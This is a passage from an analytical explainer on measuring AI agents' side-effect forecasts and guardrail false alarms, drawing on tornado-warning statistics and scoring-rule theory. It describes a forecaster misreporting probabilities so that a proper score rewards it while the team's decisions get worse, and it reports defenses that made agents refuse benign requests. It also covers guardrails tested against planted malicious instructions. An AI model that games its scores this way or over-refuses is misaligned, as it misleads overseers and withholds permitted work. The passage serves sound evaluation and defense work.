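How finely the record divides the effects can change the score as much as the forecast does. If the record of the rename divides the billing failure, which the agent predicted, into invoices, refunds and receipts, the agent's coverage rises from 67% to 80%, or four effects out of five. If it instead divides the backup failure, which the agent missed, into three, coverage falls to 40%, or two out of five. Very general entries are also a problem, because "something downstream breaks" would match everything.

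Human forecasts are often this general. *Precision of Impact Identification in Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Reports* (Said, 2002) examined 473 descriptions of impacts in 50 Malaysian reports. Only 17.3% gave a location, often a vague one such as "nearby".

The scorer should define what counts as one side effect before anyone writes a list. For software, this could reasonably be one component failing its own checks within a stated time. Each forecast entry should match at most one effect on the reference list, and a general entry should earn credit only on a separate, coarser score. Matching errors also distort coverage, in the same way as errors in deciding what happened.

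### How much language models find in safety analyses

Most studies of language models in safety analysis measure precision, the share of a model's entries that are right or useful, which doesn't count the hazards the model left out. The shares vary a lot. Siddique, Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of a model's responses, and Charalampidou and colleagues found that about half of the unsafe control actions listed by ChatGPT-4 needed expert correction.

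*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring coverage. Wu and colleagues collected 3,000 hazard analyses that certified engineers had written for car projects, all about a vehicle that accelerates or applies torque when it shouldn't. For each of 1,000 test cases, nine language models received the malfunction and a traffic situation and had to describe the hazardous event, its physical consequence and the people at risk. Another model graded each answer against the engineers' text, and Wu and colleagues converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 1.

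With a few worked examples in the prompt, the models scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on the people at risk but only about 0.2 on the chain of events leading from the malfunction to the accident. A bad judge doesn't seem to explain the gap, since on a sample of 180 outputs its grades correlated with engineers' ratings at 0.94 for the people at risk and 0.81 for the chain of events. The people at risk are probably easy to list because they are nearly always those in or near the car. Scoring only the people at risk would have shown almost perfect coverage.

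The models also dismissed some hazards after describing them. The car safety standard assigns each hazard to a risk class from A to D, or to QM, which requires no special safety measures. The models put 14.9% of the hazards that engineers had rated A to C into QM. When prompted to write out their reasoning first, they put 41.0% there. The coding agent made a similar mistake with data export.

A coverage score can't show what a forecast missed if the forecaster also wrote the list it is scored against. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) used language models for systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for commands that would be dangerous if a controller gave them, failed to give them or gave them at the wrong time. In one analysis, the model identified 15 hazards, and all 156 of its unsafe commands had a linked hazard and a safety constraint. But a program had created a slot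 for every combination of controller, command and type of error, and then derived a constraint for each, so this part of the result was complete by construction, as the paper acknowledges. It shows that no step lost an entry from the step before, but not whether the 15 hazards were enough. There is reason to doubt that any one model's list is complete, because thoroughness varied more than threefold between models from five vendors.

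### Severity weights and padded lists

Coverage treats a broken search page and a lost backup as equally important unless the scorer weights them. Severity-weighted coverage is

$$\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of effect *j*, and *c<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the forecast named it and 0 if not. Suppose billing took 8 hours to repair, export 2 and the backup 30. The agent named billing and export, so its weighted coverage is 10 hours out of 40, or 25%, compared with 67% when each service counts equally.

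As with weighted Brier scores, the scorer should set the weights beforehand, and people may disagree about them. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy center each scored 34 possible failures. For half of them, the individual scores for severity, likelihood or ease of detection differed by more than five points on a ten-point scale. The group then settled the scores by discussion, removed two failures from the reference list and added four.

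FMEA teams usually multiply the three scores to get a priority number, but this makes a poor weight because one extra point of severity can add different amounts to items with the same priority number. Scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, as do scores of 8, 3 and 8. If severity, the first score, is one point higher, the first product rises to 256 and the second to 216. Estimates of repair hours or money lost are harder to produce, but their units mean the same thing throughout the list. The forecaster shouldn't choose the weights. In the radiotherapy study by Nair and colleagues, the language models gave the new failures an average priority number of 110, whereas the experts gave them 36.

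An agent can raise any form of coverage by listing more side effects. If the company runs 100 services, an agent that names all of them will catch the three that broke, but its warning will be useless. Publishing precision next to coverage reveals the problem, since the agent's precision would be only 3%. F1 combines the two in one number, although it isn't a proper score.

A length limit also works, and it doesn't require deciding what counts as a wrong entry. If each forecaster may name only two breakages, the agent names the two it considers most probable, billing and search, and catches one of the three that occurred. With a limit of three, it adds export and catches two. The limit has to be the same for everyone and large enough for a good forecaster to name all the likely effects.

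### Scoring a forecast against software that ran

Su and colleagues avoided most of the trouble with reference lists by running the software, so their list doesn't depend on what anyone thought of beforehand. A program restores a system to a known working state, applies one change, and runs the checks on the other components. The components that stop working make up the reference list, which they call the *blast set*. This list is complete only for failures the checks can detect, so it would omit, for example, corrupted data that no test reads.

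The Software World Model, a trained language model, was compared with dependency tracing, a standard method that follows a map of which components use which. Tracing predicts that a change will break everything connected to the changed component. It gives false warnings about components that tolerate the change, and it misses components whose connection isn't on the map. In the simulated systems, these hidden dependencies accounted for 34.8% of the broken components, so tracing could catch at most about 65%.

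| F1 for predicted breakages | Dependency tracing | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| All breakages, simulated systems | 0.431 | 0.571 |
| Hidden dependencies, simulated systems | 0.189 | 0.304 |
| Hidden dependencies, real libraries | 0.137 | 0.198 |

The 0.571 is an average over three training runs, which ranged from 0.537 to 0.611 on 90 test changes. Tracing was still better for dependencies that are on the map, so a team would do well to use both methods. Scores for hidden dependencies remain low, and tracing also couldn't reach 85% of the breakages that the trained models missed. A simple statistical model that used only the types of change and connection had the highest overall F1 in one comparison. The gain therefore seems to come largely from learning from executed changes, and may not require a language model.

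The map alone also limits how well any forecaster can do. Suppose two systems have identical maps, and the same change breaks billing in one but not in the other. A forecaster given only the map and the change has to assign both the same probability. Its best choice is 0.5, which gives a Brier score of 0.25, however much data it trains on. To do better, it needs other information, such as how each service's code uses the column.

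Su and colleagues then tested whether the training helped a coding agent anticipate damage. Before making a change, the agent listed the components it expected to be affected, then chose which ones to update in advance. On real open-source libraries, the untrained agent's list included 27.6% of the components that were actually affected, and the trained agent's included 49.9%. Two other methods of training a world model reached 38.1% and 44.6%. The number of components left broken per task fell from 0.387 to 0.309.

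Longer lists are unlikely to fully explain the higher coverage, because the agents' overall score also rose, from 0.453 to 0.613, and that score subtracts points for every component left broken and every component updated. The agent still failed to list half of the affected components. It was a small model with three billion parameters, and a larger one might do better.

The experiments also showed that F1 can be misleading as a summary of such forecasts. On the real libraries, a forecaster that always predicted no breakage got a substantial F1, presumably because most changes broke nothing and an empty prediction counted as fully correct for each of them. If 70 changes in 100 are harmless, averaging F1 over changes in this way gives that forecaster 0.70, while pooling the effects of all the changes before computing F1 gives it zero.

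The other problem is that two forecasts with the same F1 can lead to different decisions. Suppose an agent can make either of two changes, one that breaks two services and one that breaks six.

| | Safer change (breaks 2) | Riskier change (breaks 6) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | names 1, correctly | names 3, all correctly | safer |
| Forecast B | names 4, of which 2 correctly | names 3, all correctly | riskier |

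All of these predictions have an F1 of 0.67, but an agent that picks the change with fewer predicted breakages will break four more services if it uses forecast B.

Su and colleagues found that forecasts with the same F1 can differ in how useful they are for making decisions. They added random errors to the true answers until their F1 matched that of the trained models. At an F1 of 0.525, the corrupted answers were better for choosing the least harmful change. At 0.546, the trained models were better for deciding which components to update in advance. Across forecasters, the extra damage from choosing the wrong change correlated at −0.93 with how often a forecaster ordered two changes correctly, but only at −0.56 with F1. A team that uses forecasts to choose between changes should therefore measure how well the forecasts rank those changes, in addition to coverage.

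### Listed AI risks and recorded incidents

Outside a simulator, the record of what happened is selective. Rao and colleagues compared the risks in developers' documentation with the 967 risks in the MIT Risk Repository, which come from research and industry frameworks, and the 869 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, which come mostly from news reports. They sorted all three collections into seven categories. These are the shares for five of the categories.

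| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Most of the developers' risks concerned bias and toxic content (44%) or technical failures (37%). These two categories accounted for 27% and 24% of the incidents.

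Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation. The table supports a weaker claim, because it compares shares of attention. Developers mentioned risks 37,401 times, including repeats, so 4% is still about 1,500 mentions of malicious use. Counted by category, both groups covered every risk. The shares would also change if developers copied their standard warnings about bias less often, since 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates of another.

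The incidents used for comparison also cover some harms better than others. A fraud with a victim makes a news story, but a gradual loss of skills or a rise in inequality may never appear as an incident. The gap between 18% and 4% therefore isn't good evidence that researchers exaggerate social harm, and Rao and colleagues defend the researchers' interest in it by pointing to this uneven coverage.

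To measure coverage, someone would have to check, for each incident, whether the model's documentation from before the incident named that harm. Many of the verdicts would depend on how much detail the scorer required. For example, one developer warned that a video model "outputs realistic faces", and scammers have since used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. A lenient scorer might count that kind of warning as having caught the harm, but it would hardly have helped anyone prevent it.

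## False alarms and where to set the warning threshold

A forecaster can usually catch more side effects by warning more often, but more of its warnings will then be wrong. Two measures of this problem have confusingly similar names. The *false-alarm ratio* is the share of warnings that were wrong, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that drew a warning:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{hits} + \text{false alarms}} \qquad\qquad \text{rate} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{false alarms} + \text{correct silences}}$$

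Meteorologists also confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. In a paper on US tornado warnings, Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) used "rate" for the share of warnings that were wrong, which is the ratio. Their correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), found that 10 of 26 journal articles using the terms departed from the accepted definitions.

The false-alarm ratio and the false-alarm rate can differ greatly. John Finley forecast a tornado 100 times in 1884 and was wrong 72 times, so his false-alarm ratio was 72%. There was no tornado on 2,752 occasions, and he forecast one on 72 of them, so his false-alarm rate was 2.6%.

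### Why the rate needs a fixed list

When the agent renamed the database column, a threshold of 0.2 would have produced two warnings about side effects, one for billing and one for search. Billing broke and search did not, so the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that were false, is 50%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that triggered a warning, so it depends on what the scorer counts as a harmless case.

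| What counts as a case | Harmless cases | False alarms | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side effect the agent listed | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Each of the company's 100 services | 97 | 1 | 1% |
| The whole action | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Padding the list with impossible effects lowers the rate in the first row, just as it improves the mean Brier score. Ten more entries with a probability of zero would lower the rate from 50% to 8%, but the ratio would stay at 50%.

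A fixed checklist prevents this. Finley's forecasts had one, because he made a forecast for each of 18 districts in each period. US forecasters now draw a warning area around a storm's likely track, so there is no obvious way to count the times they were right not to warn. The official statistics therefore use the false alarm ratio.

The scorer can also treat each action as a whole, checking whether the forecast warned of any serious harm and whether any occurred. If 950 of an agent's 1,000 changes break nothing and it warned about 38 of those, its false-alarm rate is 4%. This method is lenient because a warning about search counts as a hit even when only billing breaks. The scorer should also leave out cases where no harm was possible. *Parallax* (2026), which describes a security system for AI agents, points out that the false-alarm rate is automatically zero on turns when the agent has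 no tools and so proposes no actions. Including many such turns would make any guardrail look better.

### When most actions are harmless

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and a guardrail catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. These are the results for 100,000 actions.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
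| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 warnings are right, or 4.3%. In general, if *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and π the base rate of harm, the share of warnings that are right is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{h\pi}{h\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Catching every harmful action would raise precision to only 4.8%, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 8.3%. For half of the warnings to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

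On a benchmark where half the actions are harmful, the same guardrail would have a precision of 98%. The precision measured on such a test therefore doesn't apply to ordinary use. In guidance on testing detectors for explosives in air cargo, the Institute for Defense Analyses says test items must represent what the detector is likely to meet in operation. If that isn't practical, the tester can measure *h* and *f* separately and put a realistic base rate into the formula.

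A warning that is right 4.3% of the time is still informative, because it raises the estimated probability of harm from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 23, while the absence of a warning lowers it to about 1 in 10,000. Whether to act on a 1-in-23 chance depends on the downsides of acting.

### Finley's forecasts and the replies to them

Finley was a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps. From March to May 1884 he forecast whether conditions in each district would favor tornadoes, generally for the next eight hours. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) gives the combined counts.

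| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 |

Two months after Finley published his results, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting no tornado would have been more accurate and would have required no study of the weather. Within six months, Gilbert, the philosopher C. S. Peirce and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle had all proposed other ways to score forecasts.

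| Measure | Calculation | Finley's score |
|---|---|---|
| Finley | correct forecasts ÷ all forecasts | 0.966 |
| Gilbert's first | hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms) | 0.228 |
| Gilbert's second | the same, after subtracting the 1.8 hits expected by chance | 0.216 |
| Peirce | hit rate − false-alarm rate | 0.523 |
| Doolittle | Peirce's score × (share of warnings that were right − share of silences that were wrong) | 0.142 |

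The scores differ partly because each measure weighs false alarms differently. Someone who chooses one of these scores as a target is therefore also choosing a warning threshold, perhaps without realizing it. Under Peirce's measure, one more hit would have added 1/51 to Finley's score and one more false alarm would have subtracted 1/2,752, so a hit counted as much as 54 false alarms. Finley could have raised this score by forecasting a tornado whenever its probability was above 1.8%, the base rate. Under Gilbert's first measure, an extra tornado forecast would have helped only if its probability was above about 19%. Under simple accuracy, it had to be above 50%.

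Modern measures can be misleading too. Finley's *odds ratio* is about 45, which means the odds of a tornado were about 45 times higher after a warning (28 to 72) than after no warning (23 to 2,680). *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather research center CAWCR, instead describes the figure as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit and not a false alarm. This can't be right, because only 28 of the 100 tornado forecasts were hits.

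Some of Finley's false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported. He had reports from more than 800 stations, but he said these were too few to cover the districts.

### Tornado warnings today

Most US tornado warnings are false alarms, and the official goals allow for this. The National Weather Service aims for a detection rate of at least 72%, a false-alarm ratio of no more than 71%, and an average lead time of at least 13 minutes. It issues about 2,900 tornado warnings a year, according to NOAA's *Severe weather warnings tornadoes*, so more than 2,000 of them could be false alarms and it would still meet its false-alarm goal.

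Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, found that the service had met its false-alarm goal in 9 of the previous 12 years but had not met its detection or lead-time goals since 2011. They could not determine why detection and lead time had declined. Citing Brooks and Correia's *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (2018), they judged that the explanation most consistent with the literature is that forecasters raised their warning threshold after the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011 to reduce false alarms. Forecasters issued fewer warnings, and more tornadoes arrived without one. According to EUMeTrain's training page for meteorologists, *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)*, forecasters can lower the false alarm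 ratio by deliberately forecasting an event less often, so the ratio should appear next to the detection rate.

The Northern Tornadoes Project's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment* (2025) found that Canadian tornado warnings in 2023 and 2024 had a detection rate of 36% and a false-alarm ratio of 81%. The project gave the warnings 60.7 out of 100 on its report card, weighting detection at 60%, lead time at 30% and earlier tornado watches at 10%. False alarms carry no weight, so forecasters could improve their grade by warning everywhere all the time. The project publishes the false-alarm ratio separately and recommends issuing more warnings without significantly increasing it.

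The Canadian and US detection rates aren't directly comparable. The Canadian assessment counts a warning as a full hit even if it was issued up to ten minutes after the tornado began. The US method divides each tornado into one-minute segments and gives credit only for the segments that a warning covered.

### The probability at which a warning pays

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent damage worth *L* if the harm were on its way. If the probability of the harm is *p*, the precaution prevents *pL* of damage on average. This gives the threshold that Flores and colleagues used to compare the Brier and log scores: take the precaution when

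$$pL > C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

*L* includes only the damage that the precaution would prevent. If a check finds four out of five problems, *L* is 80% of the damage. *C* includes delay and lost work as well as the direct expense.

Because *L* differs between effects, the threshold should too. Suppose checking any one service before the rename costs $400, and a check would have prevented the following damage.

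| Service | Damage prevented | Threshold | Forecast | Check it? | Broke? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | $20,000 | 0.02 | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Search | $1,000 | 0.40 | 0.3 | no | no |
| Data export | $8,000 | 0.05 | 0.1 | yes | yes |
| Mobile app | $4,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 | no | no |

With separate thresholds, the team checks billing and data export for $800. With a single threshold of 0.2, it would have checked search instead of data export, at the same cost. Other amounts could have given a worse result.

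The rule works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. If effects that the agent assigns a probability of 0.05 actually happen 20% of the time, the team should have checked the mobile app as well.

A guardrail whose warnings are right 4.3% of the time can still be worth having, depending on how much each warning costs. If each harmful action would cause $5,000 of preventable damage, the 90 hits save $450,000, so the guardrail breaks even when each of its 2,088 warnings costs about $215. If each warning leads to a $20 check, the warnings cost about $42,000 in total. If each warning stops a task at a cost of $300, they cost about $626,000, and the company would do better without the guardrail.

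A target for the false-alarm ratio can't replace this calculation. The share of warnings that come true reflects the average probability among the warnings, which is higher than the threshold. Forecasters who warn whenever the probability exceeds 10% could find that 30% of their warnings come true.

CAWCR also says that deliberately overforecasting a rare event, such as fog at an airport, may be justified when a miss would have very serious consequences. A forecaster that reports probabilities doesn't need to exaggerate. It can report a 5% chance of fog, and the airport can decide to act at 5% while a taxi company waits for 50%.

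### Comparing systems at every threshold

Forecasters that use different thresholds are hard to compare. Claremont Graduate University's *Signal Detection* gives the example of two people in a memory test. One recognizes 70% of the old items and wrongly calls 5% of the new ones old. The other recognizes 75% of the old items but calls 24% of the new ones old. The second person has the higher hit rate but is readier to answer "old". Under the usual model, in which the strength of a memory follows a bell curve, the first person would recognize about 93% of the old items if they were as ready to answer "old" as the second.

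A *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve avoids this problem by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It runs from never warning, where both rates are zero, to always warning, where both are 100%. The area under the curve (AUC) is the measure of ranking that Turtel and colleagues used. According to Glahn (2004), Ian Mason introduced the curve to meteorology in the early 1980s, building on work by John Swets.

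The costs determine which point on the curve is best. Each extra hit saves *L* − *C*, and each extra false alarm wastes *C*, so lowering the threshold pays as long as the slope of the curve is greater than

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,C}{\pi\,(L-C)}$$

If 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, a check costs $20, and catching a harmful action prevents $5,000 of damage, a team should accept another percentage point of false alarms only if it raises the hit rate by at least about four points. Two systems with the same AUC can therefore differ in value, because one may perform better at the low false-alarm rates the team can accept and the other at rates it would never use.

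For rare harms, ROC curves can make important differences look small. Suppose two guardrails both catch 90% of harmful actions, but one has a false-alarm rate of 2% and the other 0.2%. Their points nearly touch on an ROC plot. But if 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, 4% of the first guardrail's warnings are right, compared with 31% of the second's. A *precision–recall curve*, which plots the share of warnings that are right against the hit rate, makes this difference obvious. It also doesn't require a count of correct silences, so it suits forecasters that write their own lists. However, it changes with the base rate, so curves from tests with different shares of harmful cases aren't comparable.

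### False alarms from agent guardrails

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred and three other guardrails on recorded runs by web agents that faced planted malicious instructions. Each guardrail labeled every step safe or unsafe. The published accuracy and false-alarm rate imply a minimum rate of misses. If 9.4% of all labels were wrong and at most 4.5% of all labels were false alarms, then at least 4.9% of all steps were unsafe steps that the guardrail labeled safe.

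| Guardrail | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Misses as a share of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | 78.9% | 6.2% | at least 14.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.4% | 2.5% | at least 8.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 89.5% | 5.2% | at least 5.3% |
| SafePred | 90.6% | 4.5% | at least 4.9% |

SafePred gave more false alarms than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b but missed fewer unsafe steps, so the better choice depends on which kind of error does more harm. Its false alarm rate was 4.5% per step. If errors were independent, an agent taking 30 harmless steps would have about a 75% chance of at least one false alarm. The rate also depends on the model that makes the forecasts. Chen and colleagues found that smaller models without special training often mistook reasonable exploration for high risk.

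A guardrail's settings can matter as much as its design. The system in *Parallax* blocked none of 50 legitimate actions in its default configuration and 18 of them (36%) in its strictest. A classifier trained to find malicious instructions in text caused 14 of the 18 false alarms. It labeled ordinary actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, as attacks with a confidence of 1.00. The default configuration avoids these errors by sending such actions to a language model for review. However, 50 actions are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 5%, because a guardrail with that rate would block none of them about 8% of the time.

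Error rates from one kind of harm may not apply to another. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier in production use. It caught 85% of a curated set of violations while blocking 9% of harmless cases. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of malicious instructions hidden in the material that agents read, it caught only 54% while blocking 10% of harmless cases. The classifier's categories describe harmful content, which only partly overlaps with actions that break an agent's rules. Within AgentDojo, one small model used as a judge had an AUC of 0.84 on workspace tasks but 0.44, which is worse than guessing, on tasks in the messaging app Slack. The Slack figure comes from only 21 ordinary tasks and 5 attacks.

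Defenses can also make an agent refuse whole tasks. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) compared several defenses on AgentHarm, a benchmark with harmful and benign requests. Agents without a defense rarely refused benign requests, but every defense made refusals much more common. These refusals seemed to account for much of the drop in benign performance. The paper summarizes the tradeoff with the harmonic mean of the benign score and one minus the harm score. This weights the two equally, so it can't show which defense is best for a company where nearly all requests are benign or where one harmful action would be ruinous.

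### How people respond to repeated false alarms

If people stop responding after too many false alarms, each false alarm makes later warnings less effective, and the threshold should be higher. The evidence for this is mixed. Although 76% of US tornado warnings in 2003 were counted as false alarms, Barnes and colleagues questioned the common belief that false alarms make the public less willing to respond. They also argued that the official count misrepresents the number of real false alarms. For example, someone who saw the storm pass a mile away may not consider the warning false.

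Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False alarms, tornado warnings and tornado casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with higher false-alarm ratios, after allowing for other differences. But when Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed residents of the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?*, the actual ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action, perhaps partly because people's estimates of the ratio did not match the real one. Casualties are what ultimately matters, but casualty data can't show why people died. Lim, Liu and Egnoto asked about behavior directly, so their results depend on what people say they do.

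We don't know whether either result applies to someone who supervises a coding agent. A household may get a few tornado warnings a year, each about a threat to life. An engineer might see dozens of guardrail warnings in a day, mostly about minor problems, and can approve each one with a click. A team can measure how its own reviewers respond by recording how often they overrule warnings and how long they spend on each one. It should also check whether some apparent false alarms were warnings that prevented harm.

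### How many rare harms a test needs

A guardrail that misses 5% of harmful actions has a 0.95<sup>*n*</sup> chance of catching all *n* harmful actions in a test, and this chance first falls below 5% at *n* = 59. So if a guardrail catches about 60 harmful actions without a miss, a team can conclude with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, the team would need to record about 60,000 actions from ordinary use to collect that many, and someone would have to establish which ones were harmful.

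As a rule of thumb, the number of harmful cases needed is 3 divided by the miss-rate limit. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases, or 300,000 actions. Showing that it is below 5% takes 59 cases if the guardrail catches them all, and 93 if it misses one. A guardrail that misses only 1% of harmful actions has a 55% chance of catching all 59.

Harmless cases are much easier to collect than harmful ones, but more of them are needed because useful limits on the false-alarm rate are stricter. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless actions without a false alarm.

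Testers can avoid waiting for 60,000 actions by constructing harmful cases, but it is tempting to write a few and then vary the wording. Suppose 60 cases consist of six basic situations with ten versions of each. If the guardrail always gives the same answer to every version, the test contains only six independent results, and six successes are compatible with a miss rate of up to 39%. For partial similarity, a common approximation for the effective number of cases is

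$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where *m* is the number of versions of each situation and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, the 60 cases are worth about 11, and the limit on the miss rate is 24%.

False alarms about natural events cluster too. In a student research project, Bohlmann matched the warnings from tornado outbreaks to individual storms. The first warning for each storm was seldom wrong, and most false alarms came after a storm had already produced its first tornado. Warnings about the same storm are therefore not independent evidence.

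## Actions not taken and forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose a team cancels a column rename because it was forecast to break billing. Billing keeps working, so a log that compares forecasts with outcomes will record a false alarm, even if the forecast was right. Only the action the team took has an outcome, and the forecast helped the team choose that action.

A warning about an action can prevent the harm it predicts. Meteorologists could mostly ignore this effect when they developed their scores, because a tornado warning doesn't affect whether there is a tornado.

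### Warnings that people heed

Suppose a guardrail checks 1,000 actions and blocks 100 of them. If all 1,000 had run, 60 of the blocked actions and 9 of the 900 allowed ones would have caused harm.

| | If every action had run | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 60 | 0 |
| False alarms | 40 | 100 |
| Misses | 9 | 9 |
| Correct silences | 891 | 891 |
| Hit rate | 87% | 0% |
| False-alarm ratio | 40% | 100% |

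A useful guardrail looks worthless when scored against the log. A perfect guardrail, which blocked the 69 harmful actions and nothing else, would also have a false-alarm ratio of 100%. Excluding the blocked actions doesn't help, because only misses and correct silences would remain and the hit rate would still be 0%.

It is better to record the outcome of a blocked action as unknown and then investigate a sample. The team could pick 20 of the 100 blocked actions at random and run them on a copy of the system. If 12 cause harm, about 60% of the blocks were justified, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

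People often heed a warning only partly. If the team updates billing's code and then renames the column, billing will keep working, and the forecast "the rename will break billing" will look wrong. The forecaster can avoid this by stating a condition: "If the rename goes live before anyone updates billing, the next billing run fails." If the team updates billing first, the scorer can mark the forecast as untested.

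### How a proper score can reward a false forecast

Unobserved outcomes also affect what a forecaster should report. Suppose a team can try one of two fixes for a slow report. Fix A succeeds 60% of the time and fix B 5% of the time, and the forecaster knows this. An ordinary proper score can then reward a false forecast, given these premises:

1. The forecaster gives a probability of success for each fix.
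2. The team always tries the fix with the higher forecast.
3. The team sees the outcome of that fix only, and scores only the forecast for it.
4. An honest forecast has a lower expected loss when the outcome is more predictable. Under the Brier score, the expected loss is *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the true probability.
5. The forecaster wants the lowest expected loss.

An honest forecaster reports a 0.6 chance of success for A and 0.05 for B. The team tries A, and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the forecaster instead reports 0.04 for A, the team tries B, and the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The lie cuts the forecaster's expected loss by 80%, but it also cuts the team's chance of success from 60% to 5%. The forecaster's record will still look excellent, because B nearly always fails, as forecast, and nobody tests the false forecast for A.

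The log score has the same problem, with expected losses of 0.67 for A and 0.20 for B. According to Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent the problem when the team always takes the action with the best forecast. A symmetric rule, such as the Brier or log score, doesn't treat some outcomes as better than others.

Besides favoring actions with predictable outcomes, an expert may mislead to get an action chosen whose forecast they can improve. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) describe a company that is choosing between solar and wind energy and pays experts for improving its forecasts. The company gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. If the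 expert reports this, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they haven't improved the wind forecast. If the expert still reports one-third for solar but claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar, and the expert expects a reward for correcting the solar forecast.

Scoring can reward a guardrail's forecaster for blocking too many actions. Suppose the guardrail blocks any action with a forecast probability of harm of at least 0.2, and the log counts blocked actions as harmless. A forecast of 0.2 then guarantees a Brier loss of 0.04. Letting the action run has a higher expected loss whenever the probability of harm is between about 4% and 96%. To minimize its expected loss, the forecaster would therefore report 0.2 for a change that it thinks has a 5% chance of causing harm. If the scorer ignores blocked actions instead, the forecaster can avoid any loss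 by blocking everything.

Hudson points out that selection could produce the same behavior in a forecaster that doesn't set out to deceive. A company that tries many forecasters and keeps the ones with the best scores may end up with those whose errors happen to steer the company toward predictable actions. A model trained only on historical data, which its forecasts couldn't affect, might also begin to steer people once it is in use.

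Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats them as interchangeable parts of a larger design, but they have very different costs.

### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues have the team choose at random, with probabilities that can favor the better-looking action. The scorer then divides the loss by the probability of the action that the team took. If the team takes action *a* with probability *r<sub>a</sub>*, and the forecast for that action has an expected loss of *L<sub>a</sub>*, the overall expected loss is

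$$\sum_a r_a \cdot \frac{L_a}{r_a} = \sum_a L_a$$

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing them. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each test. If every question might be graded, and those less likely to be graded count for more, students have no reason to neglect any.

Suppose the team chooses the fix with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other fix 10% of the time. An honest forecaster expects a loss of 0.24 + 0.0475, or about 0.29. Reporting 0.04 for A raises the expected loss to about 0.60, because the false forecast now counts toward it.

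The team must sometimes try B, which lowers its overall chance of success from 60% to 54.5%. Trying B only 1% of the time nearly eliminates that drop but makes the scores very noisy. If B succeeds on one of those rare attempts, an honest forecaster gets a loss of about 90.

Chen and colleagues prove that full honesty about every action requires giving each one some chance of being taken. That may be acceptable when choosing between two ways of fixing a report, but no company should delete its customer database 1% of the time to keep a forecaster honest. Hudson notes that a model would need enormous amounts of training data to learn from actions that almost never happen.

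*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids random choice by scoring forecasts of something the team can observe whatever it decides. For example, the agent could forecast whether a full search of billing's code will find a query that reads the column, instead of whether the rename would break billing. The team can run the search even if it cancels the rename. But the score then measures skill at predicting the search result, which is useful only to the extent that the result indicates whether billing would break.

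### Paying the forecaster for results

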